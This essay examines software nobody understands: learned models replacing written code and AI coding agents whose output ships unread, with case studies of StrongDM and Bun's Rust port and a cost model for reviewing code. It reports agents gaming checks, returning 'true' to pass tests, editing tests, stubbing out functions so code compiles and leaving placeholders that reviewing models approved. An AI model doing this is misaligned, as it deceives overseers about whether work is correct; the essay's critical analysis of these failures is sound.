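In early 2022, Tesla recalled cars that had a written rule letting them roll slowly through some stop signs when no one was near. The American road-safety regulator had objected, and Tesla switched the rule off with a software update. The engineers knew where the rule was and when it applied. If a network learns the same behaviour from videos of human drivers, who often roll through stop signs, there is no rule to switch off. Engineers have to find clips of full stops, retrain the network, and then test whether its driving has changed elsewhere. Many individual decisions in the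 older code had a written reason, even if nobody understood all 300,000 lines together. Rules for merging, yielding and parking can interact in ways their authors never considered, so a code base of that size may well have been opaque in places.

### The European weather model

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which supplies many national weather services, put a learned model called AIFS into regular operation in February 2025. Its conventional model divides the atmosphere into a grid and solves equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture in small time steps. AIFS, which contains no such equations, takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours ahead. It then repeats this with its own predictions to reach later days. The Centre reported that AIFS was up to 20% better than the conventional model on some measures, including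 tropical cyclone tracks, and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast.

AIFS has not replaced the conventional physical model, however, and could not easily do without it. Measurements from weather stations, balloons and satellites leave large gaps, so forecasters estimate the present state of the atmosphere by combining them with a short forecast from the physical model. AIFS starts from that estimate. Its training data, a reconstruction of the weather since 1979, also combines measurements with physics. The Centre runs both models side by side, and the conventional one works on a finer grid.

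The physical weather model was the best understood of the systems in these three cases. Its core is physics that any meteorologist can look up, although it has to approximate processes too small for the grid, such as cloud formation, and Creel's remarks about kludges in climate models apply here too. The difference between physical and learned models matters most for weather unlike anything on record. A physical model can be wrong about an unprecedented storm, but its equations still hold, whereas a learned model may be in the same position as the leap-year network, which was never trained on a year like 2100.

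### A model in place of the whole program

In all three cases a model took over part of a larger system. Karpathy describes a small system in which a model took over almost everything, in an interview he published as *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026). He had built MenuGen, an app that read the names of dishes from a photograph of a restaurant menu without pictures, sent them to an image generator, and displayed the results. Then he saw somebody give a photograph of a menu to Google's Gemini model and ask it to draw the dishes onto the menu. The model returned the menu with the pictures in place, and Karpathy concluded that MenuGen "shouldn't exist".

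MenuGen is an easy case for a trained model because its pictures only have to suggest what a dish might look like, so few of them would count as wrong. Accounts and payments also still depend on written code, but Google now does that work for its own customers.

Games are more demanding because they have rules. In 2024 a team at Google trained an image model to imitate *Doom*, a shooting game from 1993. The model draws each new frame from the most recent frames and the player's key presses, about twenty times a second, and keeps the displayed counts of health and ammunition roughly correct. People who watched short clips could barely tell them from the real game. The original program records in memory which doors the player has opened and which enemies are dead, but the model received only about three seconds of past frames, so such facts could be lost once they had been off the screen for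 longer than that.

### What resists replacement

The *Doom* model lacked a reliable record, and much of the world's software exists to keep one. A bank's ledger must be right every time, because each balance is calculated from the one before. If a model entered payments with 99.99% accuracy, it would get about 100 wrong in every million, and the chance that 10,000 entries in a row were all correct would be 37%. O'Reilly's *The road to Software 2.0* makes the same point about stock control. A learned system may make fewer mistakes than a person, but nobody can build one that is always right. Communication protocols, the agreed formats in which computers exchange messages, are stricter still, because the receiving machine rejects a message if its check number is off by a single digit.

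Training has little to offer where a short exact rule exists, partly because the rule takes far less computation. A processor adds two ordinary numbers with one instruction. A language model with a billion parameters performs about two billion arithmetic operations for each word or part of a word it produces, so it would be a wasteful way to add even if it never made a mistake. Even the small leap-year network does far more arithmetic than the written rule, which takes three divisions and a little logic.

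In one of Karpathy's own examples from 2017, researchers had used trained models in place of B-trees, the standard structure for finding records in a database, and reported up to 70% more speed with a tenth of the memory. Nine years later, the major databases still rely on B-trees. Even the learned version used the model only to predict roughly where a record was, and an ordinary search then found the exact position.

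Marton Trencseni (2025), in *Karpathy: AI is changing Software Engineering*, rejects the claim that neural networks have replaced conventional code, since operating systems, browsers, games and most business logic still run on it. His description is fair, and it fits Karpathy's 2017 essay better than the essay's slogans do, because Karpathy limited his near-term forecast to tasks where the program is hard to design and the results are easy to evaluate. Learned code has spread mainly in such tasks, and several of them, such as recognising speech, never had a good written program to replace.

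Written code can survive, though, without staying in control of the computer. In the 2026 interview Karpathy imagined computers in which a neural network is the main process and uses conventional processors for tasks that need exact answers. The ledger in such a machine would be as exact as before. An engineer could explain every line of the code that keeps it, but might not be able to explain why the network had initiated a payment.

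## Source code written by AI and read by nobody

In Karpathy's imagined computer, the ledger stays in written code that an engineer can explain line by line, but only after reading it. Some teams now ship code from coding agents without reading it. These agents are AI systems that write, run and correct source code over many steps with little human input.

### How a change ships without a reader

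Suppose an online shop sometimes charges customers twice when they click the payment button twice. An engineer describes the problem to a coding agent. The agent searches the code, makes a change, runs the test suite (automatic checks of the program's behaviour), and revises the change until every test passes. The shop's program now ignores a second payment of the same amount from the same customer within 60 seconds. The agent submits this as a pull request, a proposed change to the shared code. A second model reviews it and recommends comparing the currency as well. The agent makes that correction, the tests pass again, and the engineer reads a three-sentence summary and merges the change.

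The engineer understood the problem from the start but never learned how the solution works. While the agent worked, its context window, the text that a model works from, held the reasons for its choices. One reason was that a first attempt, with a limit of ten seconds, had failed a test for slow connections. The reviewing model received the change without this history. After the job ended, the history remained at most in a log that nobody opens.

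A year later, a customer buys two identical gift cards within a minute and receives only one. The code is readable, so an engineer soon finds the line responsible, but she can't tell whether a limit of 30 seconds would be safe. A new agent can't tell either, because it starts with the code and an empty context window. A comment would have preserved the reason for the line, but nobody asked for one.

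### StrongDM's software factory

StrongDM, a company whose products control access to customers' computer systems, made this way of working a rule. McCarthy (2026) writes in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* that he and two colleagues set up an AI team on 14 July 2025 and decided to write no code by hand. Their rules say "Code must not be written by humans" and "Code must not be reviewed by humans". McCarthy, the company's chief technology officer, traces the idea to a version of Anthropic's Claude model from October 2024. Errors from earlier models had piled up over a long job until the program collapsed, but he says long jobs with this version began to make programs more correct.

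The team made little progress until it added tests, and then the agents found ways around them. McCarthy's example is the instruction `return true`. Suppose a function decides whether a user may open a file, and the only test checks that an authorised user can. A function that always returns true passes the test but lets every user open the file. A second test, with a user who should be refused, would stop this shortcut. However, the tests were in the same codebase as the program, so an agent could also change a test to match faulty code.

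Ordinary tests had another weakness for this team because much of its software contained AI models, whose answers vary from run to run. A test that expects one exact answer can reject a different answer that is also good.

McCarthy's team therefore wrote scenarios, which describe a user's task from beginning to end, and often kept them outside the codebase. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, compares this to hiring an outside team of testers. The private tests that Pelleriti and colleagues used to expose overfitted programs work on the same principle. The protection weakens if the team keeps sending agents back until the program passes the same scenarios, because the program can become fitted to them even if no agent ever reads them.

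A language model judges the results. StrongDM defines "satisfaction" as the share of observed scenario runs that would probably satisfy the user. If the model accepts 970 of 1,000 runs, satisfaction is 97%. That figure would be the same whether the other 30 runs produced clumsy messages or left former employees with access to the payroll. The team was building software that manages permissions, so someone would have to look at the failures one by one.

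StrongDM also needed somewhere to run the scenarios. Its software works with outside services such as Slack, Jira and Okta, which limit how many requests a customer may send, so the agents built imitations of six of these services. As Willison understood it, the team gave an agent a service's public documentation and had it write a program that responded as the service would. An agent that misread the documentation could build the same mistake into the product and the imitation, and the two would work together despite the error. Jay Taylor, who created the imitations, partly addressed this by requiring each one to work with the popular client libraries for the real service, which other people had written. The imitations let the team run thousands of scenarios an hour, including failures too dangerous to try on the real services.

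StrongDM's engineers know what they asked for and can watch how the program behaves. If they follow their own rules, none of them can say why each part is as it is, so none has what Naur called a theory of the program. The team has published one of its tools, a coding agent called Attractor, as three files of detailed description with no code. Users are supposed to give the description to their own agents. This makes the description the source and the code something like a compiler's output, which programmers also rarely read. But a compiler follows fixed rules that its authors can explain, while two agents that start from the same description will write different programs.

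Willison visited the team by invitation in October 2025 and saw working demonstrations. He found it notable that anyone would build security software from code that nobody had reviewed. Neither he nor McCarthy reports how many faults reached customers or what happened when an outsider attacked the software. Their accounts establish that three people can build a complex product this way, but not that the product is secure. McCarthy also suggests that a team should spend at least $1,000 per engineer per day on the models. Willison calculates this as $20,000 per engineer per month and said the method would interest him far less at that price.

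### Moving Bun from Zig to Rust

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser and bundles the tools JavaScript developers need. It has over 22 million downloads a month. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in a year, without AI, in the programming language Zig. In May 2026 he used coding agents to translate all of Bun into another language, Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he did it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had bought Bun in December 2025, and its coding agent, Claude Code, runs on Bun. Sumner was therefore testing his employer's model on his employer's software, and most of the figures come from him.

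Sumner wanted to get rid of memory bugs. A Zig programmer has to state when the program should release each piece of memory. If she forgets, the program slowly fills the computer's memory. The program may also crash if it releases a piece twice or uses one after releasing it. Rust's compiler rejects most such mistakes. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, and Sumner estimates that translating it to Rust by hand would have taken three engineers about a year.

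Sumner began by discussing with Claude for three hours how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Agents then wrote a second document recording how long the memory for each data field had to last, and Sumner read both. After a trial on three of the 1,448 files, he started the agents on the rest. He used about 50 automated workflows over 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude running at once. In most workflows, one copy made a change, two others reviewed it, and a fourth applied their corrections. The reviewers received only the change, without the first copy's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the change was wrong.

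The reviews did catch serious errors. One was in translated code that compiled and looked plausible. The code called a library function that closes a connection after a short delay, but Rust released the connection's memory immediately. The library would then have used memory that had already been released, and released it a second time.

At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. None of the code worked at first, and the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, agents replaced the faulty functions with empty ones. They also wrote long comments to justify makeshift solutions. Sumner changed the instructions instead of repairing these solutions by hand. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

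The next step was to pass Bun's test suite, which makes over a million checks. Because the suite is written in TypeScript, it could test the Rust version without any changes. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. On 14 May every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, and Sumner merged a change that added 1,009,272 lines. He reports that the agents had not deleted or skipped any tests. The models would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

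### What the tests and reviewers missed

Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that worked in the old version but not in the new one, and his team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig's `assert` and Rust's `debug_assert!` both check that something is true. Zig runs the code inside the brackets in every version of the program, while Rust leaves the whole line out of the release version, which users receive. One such line also recorded which files a developer's browser should reload. A reviewer would have found the line almost identical in both languages, but Rust's release version skipped this step, and automatic reloading broke in some projects.

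Another regression is harder to reconcile with the claim that two models had reviewed every line. Bun keeps long file names in blocks of memory, and the Zig version had room for 2,048 in each block. An agent wrote 64 instead, with a comment calling the number a "nonzero stand-in until Phase B". Nobody replaced it, so the number of names Bun could hold fell from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded the new limit, but the tests presumably never did. A person who read the comment would have known that the work was unfinished, but the reviewing models approved the line and no later workflow went back to it.

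Sumner did read "a lot of the code" alongside the Zig original. He also monitored the workflows' output for most of the 11 days and checked that the reviewing models were catching differences between the two versions. He doesn't say how much of the code he read, but one person could not have read a million new lines closely in that time while also running the project.

### Objections from Zig's creator and others

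Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, called Bun's Rust rewrite a million lines of unreviewed code. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asks why anyone should trust a test suite to catch every bug in the Rust code when it had missed so many in the Zig code. The question is a good one, though he is hardly neutral, since Bun was the best-known program written in Zig and relations between the two projects had broken down.

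In the port, the tests were needed only to show where the new program behaved differently from the old one. The Zig version had passed them despite its memory bugs, so they could not have found those bugs, and Sumner relied on Rust's compiler for that. But Kelley is right that a test suite that missed old bugs can miss new ones too, as the 19 regressions show. Calling the code "unreviewed" is accurate only if reviews by models don't count and Sumner's own reading counts for little.

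Kelley also argues that the contrast between Zig and Rust is misleading, because a team removes bugs mainly by spending time on them. The port is poor evidence either way, because Bun's team changed the language while also doing a lot of work on memory leaks, program size and automatic testing, some of which it could have done in Zig.

Others objected to the speed. Liu (2026) notes that Sumner opened the pull request on 8 May and merged it six days later. AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) defends the port as careful engineering, citing the written guide, the trial run and Sumner's corrections to the process when agents misbehaved. Both descriptions are fair, because the procedure was careful and was designed so that nobody had to read everything before the merge.

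A more specific complaint came within days. Rust programmers use the word "unsafe" to mark code that the compiler can't check, which also shows readers where to look for memory errors. *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), a summary of a complaint on Bun's issue tracker, describes a function without this mark that could leave the program pointing to memory it had already released. The proposed fix was to add the mark. *Rust codebase audit* (2026), an AI-generated survey that Bun published on 21 May, counted 13,365 places where the compiler can't check the code. By July, according to Sumner, these places covered about 27,000 of some 780,000 lines. Many are single calls to libraries in other languages and will have to stay. The rest are there because the agents faithfully translated Zig's way of handling memory, as Sumner had asked.

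### Why a faithful port is a favourable case

Sumner says that anyone who understands the Zig code understands the Rust code. The short function he prints in both languages supports this, since the structure, the names and even the comments are nearly the same. His team had a theory of the old program, in Naur's sense, and most of it applies to the new one. If a download fails, the engineers still know which part of the program handles downloads and why it works as it does. Liu also sees the similarity, but complains that the Rust version inherits a skeleton built in Zig. Much of the new code shipped unread, but it was less opaque than StrongDM's because people already understood the design.

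When the two versions disagreed, an agent could also run the Zig version or read its code to find out what Bun was supposed to do. Most new software has no such reference. The tests had accumulated over years of Bun's use, and the agents that wrote the Rust code had no part in deciding what the right answers were. Gergely Orosz, in *The Pulse*, lists three conditions for repeating the feat: a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust test suite, and a willingness to spend heavily on the models without knowing how well it will work. He quotes the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, who finds the model best at hard, focused tasks with a clear measure of success.

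Paul Dix, a software developer whom Willison (2026) quotes, thinks this understates the achievement. In his view, AI can produce and refine very complex software if someone builds a system to verify the software and directs the AI properly. He may be right, but meeting that condition is the hardest part. Bun's team already had a verification system, but StrongDM had to invent one, and its scenarios are only as good as the team's idea of what could go wrong. Toffoli raised the same difficulty about scoring rules for artificial evolution.

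The Bun team's advantage may also shrink. Sumner plans to gradually rewrite the translated code in a style more natural to Rust, and each change takes it further from the Zig program that his colleagues know. If agents do the rewriting and nobody reads it closely, the engineers could lose track of a design they once understood. A testing program that now runs day and night offers some protection. It feeds Bun random input and passes the bugs it finds to Claude, and people review the repairs that Claude proposes. By July there had been only about 15 of these pull requests, few enough to read.

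### How the Rust version has fared

Prisma, a database company that runs customers' programs on Bun, had problems with memory leaks and with database connections that stopped working after a pause. In June it reported that the Rust version of Bun had fixed both in its tests. One test script passed 900 megabytes of memory after about 96 rounds on the old version but stayed near 118 megabytes for 4,096 rounds on the new one. Prisma had also put the Rust version into production.

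Claude Code switched to the Rust version of Bun on 17 June, two months before its stable release. Sumner says that Claude Code then started 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026) searched his copy of Claude Code in July and found the names of 563 Rust files, which confirmed the switch but not how well it had gone. Probably few people who used Claude Code that summer knew that it ran on a million lines of newly translated code.

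The stable release came on 20 August. The release notes, *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026), claim fixes for over 2,900 issues, but they cover everything since version 1.3.0, including work unrelated to Rust. Two weeks later, *Bun v1.4.1* (Jarred, 2026) announced another 202 fixes. That version introduced two faults, which Bun repaired in 1.4.2. One could make Bun rename a variable wrongly when packaging a program, so the program might run but compute wrong values. The other kept memory in use for too long.

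These counts can't settle whether the port made Bun more reliable, because they mix old bugs, new features and missing compatibility with other software. The record indicates that the port works well enough for very wide use and that its known faults were ones a team can find and repair. That is a good result for a change of this size, whether people or AI wrote it.

### How much code goes unread

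Two teams that describe their methods in public may be unusual. McCarthy names several other companies that are building software factories, and Willison reported in February 2026 that significant numbers of experienced developers had begun to stop writing code by hand. These developers may still read all their code, however, so his report does little to show how much goes unread.

Other signs suggest that many teams still try to read what agents write. Orosz lists a new trend of concern about a massive increase in the load of code review, which teams would not face if they had stopped reviewing. Zig accepts no pull requests written with language models. Loris Cro of the Zig Software Foundation, whom Willison quotes, explains that the project helps newcomers get imperfect work accepted. As Willison understands the policy, reviewers do this to develop contributors they can trust, and reviewing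 a model's code doesn't help with that, even if the code is perfect. None of these accounts gives the share of model-written code that a person has read.

Pull requests in open-source projects leave a public record, but it doesn't show how much of the code anyone read. The record of the Bun port shows thousands of separate changes and a merge after six days. The public learned what Sumner had read only when he described it almost two months later. Few developers give such a description for an ordinary pull request. If a maintainer accepts one without changes, the record contains only her approval, whether she read the code carefully or just glanced to see that the tests had passed.

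## Why it pays to use code without understanding it

Reading a pull request carefully takes an engineer hours. The company that runs the software pays for those hours but doesn't always get much in return. Leaving code unread can therefore be a sound business decision, and so can using a trained model that nobody can explain.

### A simple cost model

The following model is the author's own simplification, not a published result. Understanding a program pays its operator only if

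```
C  <  Δp × L × s
```

Here C is the cost of understanding the program, and Δp is how much that understanding lowers the probability of a serious failure. L is the loss from such a failure, and s is the share of that loss the operator bears.

C is the easiest of these to estimate for source code. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* describes 2,500 reviews by 50 developers at Cisco and concludes that nobody should read faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour. Above 1,000 lines an hour, a reviewer probably isn't looking at the code at all. Smart Bear, which made the review software Cisco used, did the analysis in 2006. It had an interest in showing that reviews work, but little reason to make them look slow.

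At 400 lines an hour, a million lines take 2,500 hours to read, which costs $250,000 at an assumed wage of $100 an hour. That is about 50% more than the roughly $165,000 spent on the models that wrote the similarly long Bun port. A person who has read every line once still doesn't have what Naur called a theory of the program. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, found that programmers who read at 200 lines an hour or less caught more than half of the defects in their code. Reading a million lines at 200 an hour would cost $500,000, and programmers would still miss many defects.

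In the table below, the costs assume 400 lines an hour. The other figures are invented, to show how the model behaves.

| Program | C | Δp | L | s | Δp × L × s | Does understanding pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script for a weekly chart, 500 lines | $125 | 20% | $200 | 100% | $40 | No |
| Online shop, a million lines | $250,000 | 2% | $5 million | 100% | $100,000 | No |
| Customer records, a million lines | $250,000 | 2% | $50 million | 20% | $200,000 | No |
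| The same records, larger share | $250,000 | 2% | $50 million | 60% | $600,000 | Yes |
| Aircraft controls, a million lines | $250,000 | 2% | $1 billion | 50% | $10 million | Yes |

Someone who needs a chart can look at the result and throw the script away if the chart is wrong. An aircraft maker would gain from understanding its software even if that cost 30 times as much as reading it once. A billion dollars is a plausible loss for an aircraft maker, since the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019 cost the company some $20 billion. The two rows for customer records differ only in who pays for a failure.

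An operator can also choose to understand only part of a program. Suppose 20,000 of the shop's million lines handle payments and account for half of the avoidable risk. Reading those lines costs $5,000 and saves an expected $50,000, so it pays even though reading the whole program doesn't.

The model's weak point is Δp. A manager can calculate C from the payroll but has to guess Δp, because companies hardly ever run two copies of a program, only one of which anybody understands. When budgets are tight, managers tend to give more weight to the cost they know than to a benefit they have guessed.

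### Cheap code and expensive reading

Sumner estimated that translating Bun by hand would have taken three engineers a year. At 2,000 hours each and $100 an hour, that would have cost $600,000, but three people would have known the new code well by the end. People gain much of their understanding of code by writing it, so a team that uses coding agents has to pay separately for the time to understand the result. As models get cheaper, this expense grows relative to the price of the code, unless people also find a faster way to read.

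A company's total bill for AI can still rise. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer announced that engineers should double their merged pull requests within a year. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

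That comes to roughly $19 per pull request by April 2026. The median pull request changed 61 lines, which would cost about $15 to read at the rate used above, so reading an ordinary change costs about as much as generating it. But the company could buy more model output at any time, while its reviewers' hours were limited.

### Reviewers who can't keep up

By April 2026 the company had met its target. The average developer submitted 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, although He and colleagues attribute only about a 1.5-fold increase to AI. Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold.

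The company dealt with this mainly by having AI review pull requests. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. People also commented less often when they did review, as the share of pull requests with a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at about half. Late in the period, the company began to approve some changes automatically. The chief technology officer's measure, the number of merged pull requests, does not show how they were reviewed or approved.

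The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is some evidence that Δp is small for everyday changes, at least over a few weeks. But it shows little about rare and expensive failures, which account for most of the value of understanding in the model. He and colleagues also point out that their measures miss incidents and maintenance problems, and that this company was unusually well placed, with no limit on its AI budget.

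Other companies have let the unread code pile up. The Star's *The Big Bang* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, describes a financial services company whose output rose from 25,000 to 250,000 lines a month after it adopted the coding tool Cursor. It soon had a million lines waiting for review. At 400 lines an hour, reading each month's code would have taken about 63 hours before the change and 625 after it, which is enough work for seven or eight people reading four hours a day. The line counts come from the head of StackHawk, a security company that was working with the firm and stands to gain from such worries. But Gergely Orosz also recalls that directors began calling review the new bottleneck in January 2026, and he describes a boom in AI review tools since February.

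The effect of AI on review is harder to isolate in public code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79% of merged open-source pull requests written by a person with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Contributors with little stake in a project got such changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than its core members did. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. People there reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did.

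That gap disappears when the analysis is weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people probably account for it. Among those the paper calls fleet operators, the rate fell below 30%, but it had been only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents came into use, so part of the difference comes from how these people already worked.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. Developers who adopted every generation of AI tools produced about 17 times as many lines of code as before, but only 2.5 times as many pull requests and 1.3 times as many releases. The researchers attribute this gap to the human work that remains at each stage. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, where zero would mean that the two are useful only in fixed proportions,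 like left and right shoes. With an elasticity this low, even unlimited code would increase releases by only a limited amount.

The estimate covers all the human work after the code is written, including decisions about what to release, so it doesn't show how much of the delay comes from review. Still, a manager who sees 17 times as much code but only 1.3 times as many releases has a strong reason to cut whatever human steps she can. Human review is easy to cut because a model can do the review within minutes.

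### Competition on speed

Reading also delays the product. Five engineers who divided a million lines between them and read for four hours a day would need 125 working days, or about six months. If the product would earn $100,000 a month, the delay would cost $600,000, more than twice the cost of the reading. Each engineer would also know only a fifth of the program.

Customers can compare the features and prices of software, but they can seldom tell whether anyone at the supplier could explain the code. Suppliers that read their code therefore bear the cost of the delay, which their rivals avoid, and have little they can show customers to justify a higher price.

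Some employers also pressure staff to use AI. He et al. mention that Shopify made effective use of AI a basic expectation of every employee, and that Coinbase dismissed engineers who would not adopt the tools. An engineer under such a policy can easily show how many changes she has merged, but has no comparable figure for how well she understands them.

Companies respond to competition differently. Futurism reports that Sachin Kamdar of the startup Elvix requires a person to review all code, because otherwise something will break and nobody will know why. The speed advantage may also be smaller than managers expect. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four marketplaces they examined, but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. Either many of the new apps are poor, or users need longer to find them.

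### Losses that come later or fall on others

A company that doesn't read its code saves the cost of reading on the day it ships, and any failure comes later, when the manager who made the decision may have left. If the company discounts future money at 15% a year, a loss five years away counts for about half its size. A startup with an even chance of closing before then can halve it again. For the customer records with a 60% share, the two halvings reduce the expected saving from reading from $600,000 to about $150,000, which is less than the cost of reading.

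Other people often bear most of the loss. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The insurer Parametrix estimated the direct losses of large American companies, not counting Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. CrowdStrike's standard terms limited its liability to each customer to the fees that customer had paid. The case shows how small s can be even when the people harmed are paying customers, though opacity was hardly the problem, since CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 78 minutes.

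For people who aren't customers, s can be close to zero unless a court intervenes. The American computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that companies selling risk scores to courts lose very little if a wrong score helps to keep a harmless person in jail. She also disputed the usual excuse for opaque models, that they predict better.

### Whether opacity buys accuracy

Reading a learned model's parameters explains almost nothing, so an operator who wants to understand her model usually has to replace it with a simpler one. For learned code, C therefore includes any extra mistakes the simpler model makes, rather than the expense of reading the code.

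In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, Rudin argued that this cost is often close to zero. Her main example is the prediction of whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. American courts had been using COMPAS, a secret commercial formula that can take more than a hundred facts about a person. A computer search found this list of rules instead:

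```
if   age is 18–20 and sex is male                →  arrest
else if  age is 21–23 and prior offences are 2–3 →  arrest
else if  prior offences are more than 3          →  arrest
otherwise                                        →  no arrest
```

The list was about as accurate as COMPAS on records from Broward County, Florida. Anyone can see what the list does and object to it, for instance because it treats young men and young women differently. The comparison is limited evidence against complex models in general, because COMPAS is opaque mainly through secrecy and nobody predicts re-arrest very well.

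Rudin also argued more generally that when data are noisy, many different models predict about equally well, and a large enough collection of them probably includes one that people can read. Engineers who can read a model also notice errors in their data more easily, which may lead to better predictions. She conceded that readable models can take considerably more computing and expert work to build. An opaque model may therefore save effort even when it is no more accurate.

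Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made the opposite case in 2020. He imagined an AI surgeon that can't explain itself but cures 90% of its patients, while a human surgeon cures 80%, and asked whether people would want the law to forbid the AI surgeon. Hinton assumes the gap in accuracy that Rudin disputes, so he doesn't answer her, but where such a gap exists, a ban would mean fewer patients cured. The philosopher Alex John London had argued in 2019 that doctors already use treatments without knowing how they work, as they did when they prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. He wanted careful tests of accuracy more than explanations.

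Results since then have depended heavily on the kind of data. In a 2025 paper, Sven Kruschel and colleagues compared seven additive models with seven common machine-learning methods on 20 sets of tabular data, the kind that fits in a spreadsheet with columns such as age and income. Additive models give each input its own curve and add up the results, so an analyst can plot every curve and see, for example, how much a higher income raises a credit score. The researchers found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability.

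But opaque models for tables have also improved. In a paper published in *Nature* in January 2025, TabPFN, a neural network trained on millions of artificial tables, beat earlier methods on tables of up to 10,000 rows. Its developers rescaled the scores within each dataset, so a large lead can correspond to a small difference in accuracy. Yet for a lender that makes a million decisions a year, a gain of a tenth of a percentage point in accuracy means 1,000 more correct decisions.

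Images and language are different because a single pixel or letter means little by itself. In 2019, Rudin and colleagues presented a classifier that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training photographs, and it was nearly as accurate as ordinary networks. However, a neural network still determines which parts are alike, and critics later showed that compressing an image could distort the comparison. In February 2026, the startup Guide Labs released a language model designed to let people trace its output to concepts and training data. The company's chief executive estimated that the model had about 90% of the capability of existing ones.

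Rudin's argument therefore holds up well for loans, re-arrest predictions and similar uses of tabular data, where an opaque model mostly saves a company work. For translation or driving, no readable program comes close to trained models, so an operator who insisted on a readable program would get a much worse product.

### Maintenance bills

The model so far counts only failures, but understanding a program also makes it cheaper to change. IfSQ's *Code Inspection Boosts Productivity*, a summary of older research, reports that typically two-thirds of development effort comes after a program's first release. If the owner of the million-line shop expects to spend $2 million on later changes, and understanding the code would save 15% of this, the saving is $300,000, which is more than the cost of reading the code even if nothing ever fails. Understanding long-lived software may therefore be worth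 the cost even where the table shows that preventing failures alone would not justify it.

Some of the older claims about such savings are hard to believe. IfSQ also cites an IBM finding that each hour of inspection prevented about 100 hours of related work. At that rate, the 2,500 hours of reading would save 125 working years on a program that three engineers could have translated in a year. *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016) makes the more modest claim that programmers who review their own work before testing it improve its quality at no net cost. The data come from training courses, where people read programs they had just written and already understood.

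Evidence on AI-written code is mixed. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* describes a New Relic study that found nearly twice as many critical problems in running AI-generated code as in human code that colleagues had reviewed. New Relic sells tools that monitor running software, and its comparison doesn't separate the effect of AI from the effect of review. However, He and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which developers had no more trouble extending code that others had written with AI than code written without it.

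At the company He and colleagues studied, AI raised output by about 44% in collections of code dating from 2022 or later. In older collections, output rose by about 12%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The newer code also uses more modern technology, so age may not be the cause. But if agents do help less with old code, companies can't count on them to maintain today's unread programs cheaply in ten years.

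A program is now easy to copy with AI, but its owner also has to keep updating it as the world around it changes. In November 2026 Daniel Stenberg, who created the widely used file-transfer program curl, commented on several versions that others had rewritten in Rust with AI. Willison quotes him as saying that his team had made over 200 bug fixes in little more than three weeks, and that none of the rewrites had them. Stenberg asked whether the copies would keep up.

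### Insurers and buyers

Insurance reduces the operator's share of a loss, which weakens the operator's reason to understand the software. When an insurer excludes AI-related losses, the operator's share rises again. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude such losses from business policies. One underwriter called the output of AI models "too much of a black box". AIG said it had no current plans to use its exclusion. Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026.

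An exclusion that raised s from 20% to 60% would make the customer records program in the table worth understanding. A company may also simply accept the risk. Insurers don't necessarily require operators to understand their systems either. Armilla, a startup that began offering AI cover through Lloyd's of London in 2025, assesses how well a system works and pays if its performance later falls below that level. An operator can pass such an assessment without being able to explain the system.

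Buyers can ask for more, but suppliers can meet some of their demands as a formality. Many business customers want their software suppliers to pass a SOC 2 security audit, in which auditors commonly check that a second person approved each change. An approval without comment is usually enough, and half of the approvals in the study by He and colleagues had no comment.

Lenders have a stronger reason to insist on explanations. American law requires them to tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, so a credit score is of little use to them unless its supplier can provide those reasons. FICO, the best-known supplier, has long built its scores from scorecards that add points for each fact about a borrower, which makes it easy to find the facts that lowered an applicant's score the most.

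Aircraft makers face the strictest demands. To certify the most critical flight software, they normally follow DO-178C, a standard that requires them to trace the source code back to written requirements and show that their tests have exercised every part of it. They must do this before an airline can fly passengers in the aircraft, so they pay for much of their understanding before the software brings in any revenue.

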